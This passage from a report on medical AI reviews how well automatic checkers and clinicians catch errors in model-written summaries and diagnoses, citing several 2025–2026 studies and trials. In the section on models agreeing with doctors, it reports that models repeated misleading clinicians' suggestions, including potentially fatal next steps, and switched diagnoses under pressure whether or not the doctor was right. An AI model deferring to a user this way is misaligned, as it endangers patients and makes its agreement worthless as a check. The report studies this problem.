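On the model-written summaries, *VeriFact* matched the clinicians' final verdict for 92.7% of sentences and 88.8% of single claims. Individual clinicians agreed with one another on 84.7% of sentences and 88.5% of claims. This comparison slightly favors the software, because a verdict settled by several people varies less than one person's opinion. Most of the statements were also true, and true statements are easier to agree on. Where at least one clinician had marked a claim as not supported, the clinicians' agreement was only 34%. A two-to-one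 split among three clinicians gives 33% agreement between pairs, so if the 34% is an average over pairs, the three rarely all agreed that a claim was unsupported.

The system did worse on the doctors' own summaries, matching the clinicians on about 79% of claims when the two negative labels were merged. The doctors had used bedside conversations and notes from other wards that the system did not have. A similar drop might occur whenever a doctor adds something new to a model's draft.

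Automatic checkers also raise false alarms. Jin and colleagues ran their checker on 57,000 citations in clinical guidelines published between 2015 and 2025 and flagged about 5% as contradicted by the source. Two reviewers examined 100 of the flagged citations and confirmed only 32. That rate still implies that roughly 1.5% of the citations in these guidelines contradict the statements they are meant to support. Checking whether a reference leads to the right article is much easier. The cardiology researchers' automatic checker caught 60 of 62 problem references and wrongly flagged only about 1.4% of the sound ones.

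### Why near-true errors defeat checkers

False medical answers are hardest to detect when they are close in meaning to the correct ones. *MedHallu* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found this by having a model write false answers to 10,000 medical questions and testing whether other models could tell them from the correct ones. On the hardest questions, the best model had an F1 score of 0.625. F1 combines the share of false answers that a checker flags with the share of its flags that are right. A checker that flagged every answer would score 0.67 on a test with equal numbers of true and false answers.

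Kwok, Qian and colleagues (2026) argue in *MedFabric* that even these scores are too high, because people wrote the true answers and a model wrote the false ones, so a checker could tell them apart by style. They had GPT-4o rewrite the true answers and then change a single detail, usually one word or number, to make 646 pairs. In one pair, a sign of higher mortality in patients "with" head injuries became a sign of higher mortality in patients "without" them. Both versions are fluent and sound equally medical.

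| What the checker had to work with | Score (guessing earns about 50%) |
| --- | --- |
| The answer alone | 60% for GPT-4o, the best model |
| The correct passage | up to 91% |
| A wrong passage | as low as 35% |

The models did worse with a wrong passage than with no passage, because they relied on it. Three people with biomedical training scored 53.3%, barely better than guessing, even though they could consult a retrieved extract. The extract often lacked the detail needed to settle the question. The team deliberately made the test hard by keeping only alterations that had already fooled a model. When the annotators later checked a sample of the alterations against the full sources, they confirmed about 86% as real errors, so some of the answers scored as wrong are debatable.

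How easily an error is caught also depends on its type. A representative checker caught 82% of reversed comparisons (such as "higher" for "lower"), 76% of changed numbers and 59% of flipped negations. A checker can look for a number in the passage, but a flipped negation leaves every medical term in place, so a search for matching terms finds a good match for a false statement. Wrong negations were also common in the GPT-4 clinic notes that Asgari and colleagues checked.

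Kwok and colleagues raised the score from 61% to 74% by having the checker decline to answer when the passage had little in common with the question. But the wrong passages in their test were easy to reject because they were almost entirely unrelated to the questions. In a patient's record, the wrong passage is more likely to be last year's note about the same drug, which would share most of its words with the right one and might pass the filter.

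Scores on other tests are higher but hard to interpret. On five sets of medical claims paired with articles, Llama 3.3, GPT-4o and GPT-5 all gave the expected label 72% to 74% of the time. Jin and colleagues' model, which is small enough to run cheaply, did about as well. When they re-examined 200 of its errors, they attributed about 70% to debatable labels or badly written claims. For example, one claim listed several treatments for post-traumatic stress, and the article covered only some of them. The model answered "partial agreement", which seems fair, but the expected label was "neutral". The true accuracy of these models may be closer to 90%, though nobody re-examined the answers that matched a label, and some of those labels may also be wrong.

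Most of these checkers use models from 2024 and 2025. Newer models probably read passages more accurately, but they would still need the right passage. A model's stated confidence can't replace checking against the passage, because it is often as high for wrong answers as for right ones.

### Why checking suits extraction better than diagnosis

Suppose a model diagnoses the invented patient with bleeding varices, citing his black stools, low haemoglobin and raised urea. A checker would split this into four claims and find support for the three findings. It would label the diagnosis "not addressed", because the record doesn't mention varices. If the model had correctly diagnosed a bleeding ulcer for the same reasons, every label would be the same. The evidence against varices is the daily ibuprofen and the lack of any sign of liver disease, and a wrong answer can omit both.

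A checker could also assess whether the findings make varices likely, but it would then be making its own diagnosis and might make the same mistake as the model it was checking.

Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing cases with known answers. Jang and colleagues picked their three tasks because each had a verifiable correct answer and a text they could use to judge the model's reasoning. For the exam questions, that text included a human-written explanation. A doctor with a new patient has no verified answer or reference text to check the model's output against.

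Another approach is to have a model mark each answer against a rubric, a list written in advance of what a good answer should contain. Farrow and colleagues tested rubrics from three medical benchmarks by planting one error in each of a set of answers from o3. The scores often did not change. In one case, an answer with a hundredfold overdose scored about the same as the safe original.

Rubrics worked best when they named the exact fact to check. In a separate test on difficult pairs from *MedHallu*, the correct answer scored higher than the false one in about 77% of pairs when a detailed rubric was used. Without the criteria that named specific facts, that share fell to about 47%, and many more pairs tied. Adding criteria for known types of error improved detection, but someone had to anticipate the error, and the new criteria also flagged some of the original answers. A rubric writer can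 easily anticipate that a summary might give the wrong dose, but a diagnosis can go wrong in far more ways, and the writer would need to think of the alternatives that the model had missed.

Claim checking misses some errors in extraction too. It tests only what the model wrote, so *VeriFact* would not detect that a summary left out an aortic graft. It also treats everything in the record as true, which is reasonable for a summary meant to reflect the record, but a doctor making a diagnosis sometimes has to doubt the record. If someone recorded the wrong disease years ago and others copied it into later notes, a model that repeats it will pass the check with several supporting passages.

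## How often clinicians catch the errors

In April 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, published a policy making the physician "ultimately responsible for the use of AI". Ashoo, who quotes the policy, notes that the federation also accepts that physicians may be unable to explain how a system reached its recommendation. Hospitals that let models draft notes also rely on doctors to read the output and correct mistakes. If doctors caught nearly every error, it would matter much less whether extraction or diagnosis produced more of them.

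The main threat to this arrangement is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. A doctor who would have made the correct diagnosis alone may abandon it after reading a wrong one. Medical Economics describes research on the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, in which people override advice from software even after learning that the software is more accurate than they are. The effect is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians. So a doctor who rejects a wrong answer hasn't necessarily spotted the error, and a good test of detection has to include correct output too.

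### Junior clinicians and trainees

The lowest detection rate comes from a September 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine*. Junior clinicians assessed medical information that GPT-4o had generated for simulated patient encounters. According to Ashoo, they detected 15.8% of the hallucinations, and 13% of the clinicians found none. They did no better when the clinical stakes were higher.

If every clinician had the same 15.8% chance of catching each hallucination, about 13% would find none after reading twelve (0.842^12 ≈ 0.13), so the 13% who found none may not have been less careful than the others. The result on stakes is more worrying, because one might hope doctors would read dangerous statements more carefully. The average summary in the Mount Sinai evaluation had about seven flagged facts, and a reader who caught 15.8% of them would miss about six.

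Trainee general practitioners in China did slightly better. In *Integrating AI into clinical education*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o answer 386 questions from a practice exam in general medicine. Senior general practitioners identified 87 hallucinations, of which 74 were wrong answers and 13 were right answers with faulty explanations. The team then showed trainees at four hospitals equal numbers of correct and hallucinated answers and asked them to mark each as correct, incorrect or uncertain. The trainees worked in group sessions so they could not look anything up.

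The abstract gives the trainees' accuracy in detecting hallucinations as 55%, but that figure covers both halves of the test, and a trainee who accepted every answer would have scored 50%. The median trainee accepted 86% of the correct answers and 74% of the hallucinated ones, and so recognised only 26% of the hallucinations. (The 137 trainees do not include five whose questionnaires had "all correct answers". If those five judged everything correctly, leaving them out made the group look slightly worse. If they simply ticked "correct" every time, it made the group look slightly better.)

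The trainees also failed to accept 14% of the correct answers, so their doubts were not a very reliable sign of a hallucination. GPT-4o hallucinated on about 23% of the exam questions. At that rate, only about a third of the answers the trainees doubted would contain a hallucination.

The trainees were worst at judging GPT-4o's answers about clinical cases, which were also the questions it got wrong most often. It got 44.2% of them right after expert checking, compared with 80.1% across the whole exam.

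### Physicians with 20 hours of AI training

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested 44 fully qualified physicians in Pakistan who had already completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Their trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, appeared in *NEJM AI* in April 2026.

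Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult GPT-4o's recommendation for each one. Half the physicians received unmodified recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. MedPath's entry for the trial describes these errors as subtle but clinically significant, and as ones trained doctors should be able to identify.

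Three reviewers, who did not know which group a physician belonged to, scored the differential diagnosis, the evidence for and against it, and the proposed next steps. Physicians who received flawed recommendations scored about 14 points lower after statistical adjustment. They named the right disease first in 76% of cases, compared with 90% for the other physicians.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation. Only half of the cases contained errors, so if the other half made no difference, scores on the flawed cases fell by about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the rest were unaffected, those who consulted it lost about 40 points on each flawed case. This estimate is rough, but it is closer to the situation of a doctor whose software shows a draft for every patient.

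Every physician in the trial had 20 hours of AI training, and it did not prevent the problem. Ashoo concludes from the trial that the training made no difference, but untrained physicians might have done worse.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information from any source has this effect. A doctor who reads a wrong diagnosis in a colleague's referral letter may also stop looking for the right one. The trial can't test this, because no group received the same errors attributed to a colleague. It also had no group that worked without recommendations, so part of the 14-point gap may come from correct recommendations helping the control group.

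If doctors follow wrong suggestions whether they come from software or from people, "automation bias" may be the wrong name for the problem, but a doctor's review of a model's output still offers little protection. In that case, teaching doctors to distrust software would help less than having them form an opinion before they hear anyone else's.

Other research does include a baseline. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study in which 223 healthcare professionals were significantly less accurate with incorrect AI recommendations than without them.

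### Students and persuasive explanations

In a trial reported in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave 111 medical students 25 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. A third of the students saw no explanation, a third saw correct AI-generated explanations and a third saw misleading ones. The misleading explanations often started from accurate premises and argued for a false conclusion. The figures below come from Solan (2026), in *Study: AI misinformation 'significantly' lowers diagnostic accuracy*.

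| | No explanation | Correct explanation | Misleading explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions answered correctly | 21% | 23% | 9% |
| Wrong answers that matched the misleading explanation | 25% | 30% | 70% |
| Mean confidence, out of 3 | 1.42 | 1.90 | 1.92 |

The students had not yet begun their main clinical rotations and had little knowledge to test an explanation against. A score of 21% is about what guessing would produce on questions with five options. Any explanation made the students more confident, and when it was misleading, they were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

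Students who saw misleading explanations chose the option these promoted on about 64% of the questions (0.91 × 0.70), compared with about 20% in the group without explanations, but correct explanations raised the share of right answers by only two percentage points. This difference is odd because students who were close to guessing presumably couldn't tell true explanations from false ones, so they should have followed both about equally often. Perhaps the correct explanations pointed less clearly to an answer, although the researchers matched the two sets for length and format. Teng and colleagues conclude that AI falsehoods harm novices more than correct guidance helps them. That conclusion depends on the two sets being equally persuasive, which seems unlikely given these results.

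According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), almost every type of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, but explanations don't necessarily help them tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

### Does experience protect?

Experienced doctors seem harder to mislead. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study by Xu and colleagues (*Nature Medicine*, August 2026) in which nearly 800 people used an AI tool that diagnosed skin conditions and explained its reasoning. With these explanations, laypeople's accuracy rose by about 13% when the tool was right and fell by about 21% when it was wrong. Primary care physicians' accuracy held steady even when the tool was wrong. Medical students deferred to wrong advice noticeably more than the physicians.

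Xu argues that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced users may treat it as part of the evidence. This would also account for how the students in Teng and colleagues' study behaved. But even the physicians deferred more when they saw the tool's answer before forming their own.

*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* reported a similar result for physicians and students who diagnosed ear infections from eardrum images with suggestions from an invented AI system. Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy overall but did not mislead the most experienced physicians, who still benefited from the support. That benefit makes the result better evidence of expertise than resistance to wrong suggestions alone, because a doctor who completely distrusted the software would have gained nothing from it.

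In both studies, the physicians could examine the skin or eardrum themselves in a few seconds. Text about a long record takes far longer to check, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer more to output as it becomes harder to verify.

Practising doctors did much worse when they had only text to judge. Yesil (2026), in *ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts*, describes a test of 20 emergency physicians and trauma surgeons at four German hospitals. Each read four research abstracts written by GPT-5, half of them built around a false claim. The doctors would have acted on 31 of the 40 accurate abstracts they read and 23 of the 40 false ones, rejecting only 43% of the false ones. They rated the two kinds almost equally accurate. The survey was small and measured intentions, and a doctor might look up the full study before changing a patient's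 treatment.

None of these studies tested senior specialists who had the full record. The physicians in the dermatology study worked in primary care, and the German doctors had no source to consult. A gastroenterologist who checks a model's summary of a gastroenterology patient against the notes should do better than any of these groups, but nobody has measured how much better. Even that specialist would probably miss some errors, since Kim and colleagues' expert annotators often disagreed about what was wrong with the cases open to them.

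### Doctors who had treated the patient

In the most realistic test, researchers in a paediatric emergency department randomly assigned 153 children to discharge documents assembled from a standard template or drafted by an open-weight model. They analysed 117 of the children, including 58 with AI drafts. According to Yesil, clinicians removed 18 of the model's 22 unsupported additions (82%) but caught only 6 of its 22 wrong expansions of abbreviations (27%).

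The numbers are small, but a gap this large is unlikely to be chance. A plausible reason is that a clinician who has just treated the child may notice added details of something that never happened. A wrongly expanded abbreviation may be harder to notice because it replaces something that really was in the notes. The African advice tool's misreading of "FGC" was easy to spot, but most wrong expansions are probably much closer to what a reader expects.

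Clinicians edited 48 of the model's 58 drafts, but 20 of the 44 errors in the drafts remained in the final documents, about one for every three drafts. A hospital could not have relied on the number of edits to tell whether clinicians had caught the errors.

Reviewers found no discrepancies with serious consequences in the 117 final records meant for physicians, and families understood both kinds of document about equally well. But because the sample included only 58 AI drafts, serious errors could occur in up to about 5% of documents without one appearing in the sample.

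Human review can work much better than this. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But speech recognition tends to substitute similar-sounding words that often make no sense in context, whereas a language model's errors usually do make sense. The paper also warns that omissions are particularly hard to spot because the reader has to notice what is missing.

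### A traffic light for doubtful answers

Software might help doctors recognize which answers to doubt. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in a follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training assessed six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, which contained deliberate errors in three cases. Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. The researchers calculated each rating by averaging the ratings of three models from different families.

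The physicians with the signals scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The benefit is probably real but could be very small. The score covers all six cases, so some of the gain may come from physicians trusting the correct recommendations more. The trial also can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the coloured light.

A larger doubt is that the researchers inserted these errors on purpose, and three other models could reasonably be expected to recognise many of them. Models also make some of the same mistakes, so a panel drawn from the 11 that failed Farag's cough case might have approved the wrong diagnosis.

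The signal may have helped because it comes from outside the doctor's own judgement. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, ten Japanese physicians had to decide in each case whether to trust an older diagnostic system. They decided correctly 61.5% of the time. Their diagnoses were right in 41.5% of cases, no better than the 46% for ten colleagues who did not have to make that decision.

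### When the model agrees with the doctor

Doctors may also use a model to check their own diagnosis and be reassured when it agrees. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested how reliable that agreement is. They used 61 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* series and eight models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which they ran with different reasoning settings for a total of 21 variants.

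Each model first received the case alone. It then received the same case with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps, and an instruction to do its own analysis. One version of the list came from an expert and included the correct diagnosis. The misleading version left out the correct diagnosis and recommended steps an inexperienced doctor might choose.

The expert's list increased the share of answers containing the correct diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Some of this gain came from copying, because the list included the correct diagnosis. The misleading list reduced the share by an average of 5.4 points, and by 29.8 points for GPT-4o. GPT-5's share fell by 10.4 points with reasoning switched off but by no more than 4.4 points at its higher reasoning settings, and Gemini 3 Pro's barely changed.

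Expert clinicians had rated some of the misleading next steps as potentially fatal. The average model repeated 32.1% of these at least once in 20 runs, and GPT-4o repeated 77.8%.

When the model could see the expert's list of diagnoses, the share of its answers that had at least three diagnoses in common with that list rose from 65.8% to 93.5%. A doctor would find this overlap hard to notice because the answer reads as the model's own analysis. What appears to be a second opinion partly repeats the expert's.

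A model's agreement with a doctor is good evidence that the doctor is right only if the model is much less likely to agree when the doctor is wrong. Lopez and colleagues measured this by having a simulated clinician argue with each model. The clinician argued for the correct diagnosis if the model had chosen a wrong one, and for a plausible wrong diagnosis if the model was right. The last column below assumes that the doctor and the model disagree at first, and that one of them is right, with equal probability for each.

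| Model | Switched when the doctor was right | Switched when the doctor was wrong | Chance that the doctor is right, once the model has switched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 99.6% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97.0% | 51% |
| Qwen3-80B, without reasoning | 93.5% | 74.6% | 56% |
| GPT-5, without reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% | 65% |
| GPT-5, with more reasoning | 26.3% | 6.2% | 81% |

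A doctor who persuades GPT-4o to change its answer learns almost nothing about the patient, because GPT-4o would have switched whether the doctor was right or wrong. Agreement from GPT-5 with more reasoning is stronger evidence that the doctor is right, but that model also rejected nearly three-quarters of the correct arguments. Its refusal to switch would lower the doctor's chance of being right only from 50% to 44%, so it is a poor reason to back down.

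When the researchers added a statement that the clinician was not confident in their reasoning, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash regained the accuracy they had lost to the misleading list, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also improved. Running each case 20 times and keeping only the next steps that appeared in more than half of the runs cut the repetition of potentially fatal advice from 32.1% to 5.3%, but also discarded some of the helpful steps.

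Lopez and colleagues suggest that doctors who use the most compliant models should ask for an answer before sharing their own view. But in the dermatology study, physicians who saw the AI's answer first deferred to it. Doctors and models both tend to follow an opinion given before their own. A doctor can avoid this by writing down a diagnosis, getting the model's answer without revealing that diagnosis, and only then comparing the two.

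A doctor's opinion and a model's output are independent only if each is based on the record itself. If both are based on the same summary, one omission could make both wrong.

### What a survey of users can't show

Most of the 70 respondents counted in the revised version of Kim and colleagues' survey had encountered medical hallucinations, so hallucinations do reach users, who notice some of them. Surveys like this cannot measure how many errors clinicians miss, because respondents can report only the errors they noticed.

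Suppose two doctors each read 100 hallucinations in a year, and one catches 90 while the other catches 16. Both would say in a survey that they had encountered hallucinations, but the more careful doctor would report more of them and might seem to be using a worse model.

### Are extraction errors or diagnostic errors easier to catch?

No study in this report gives the same clinicians both diagnostic and extraction errors and compares how many of each they catch. The trials by Qazi and colleagues and by Teng and colleagues measured the quality of people's answers, not the share of errors they detected. The studies that report this share differed in their readers, materials and rules.

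| What the readers checked | Readers | Errors caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o's information in simulated encounters | Junior clinicians | 15.8% |
| GPT-4o's answers to exam questions | General practice trainees | 26% |
| Wrong abbreviation expansions in discharge drafts | Emergency clinicians | 27% |
| False claims in research abstracts | Emergency and trauma doctors | 43% |
| Unsupported additions in discharge drafts | Emergency clinicians | 82% |

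The two results for discharge drafts differ by 55 points, even though they come from the same clinicians and documents and both concern faithfulness to the record. A single detection rate for extraction errors would therefore depend heavily on the mix of errors in the test, and the same is probably true of diagnostic errors.

Extraction errors may be easier to catch than diagnostic errors for a doctor who opens the record. They may be harder to catch for one who doesn't, because a proposed diagnosis at least gives the doctor a reason to consider whether it fits. Researchers could test this by planting one error of each kind in the output about each patient, giving half the doctors the time and access to check the record, and counting how many errors of each kind each group finds.
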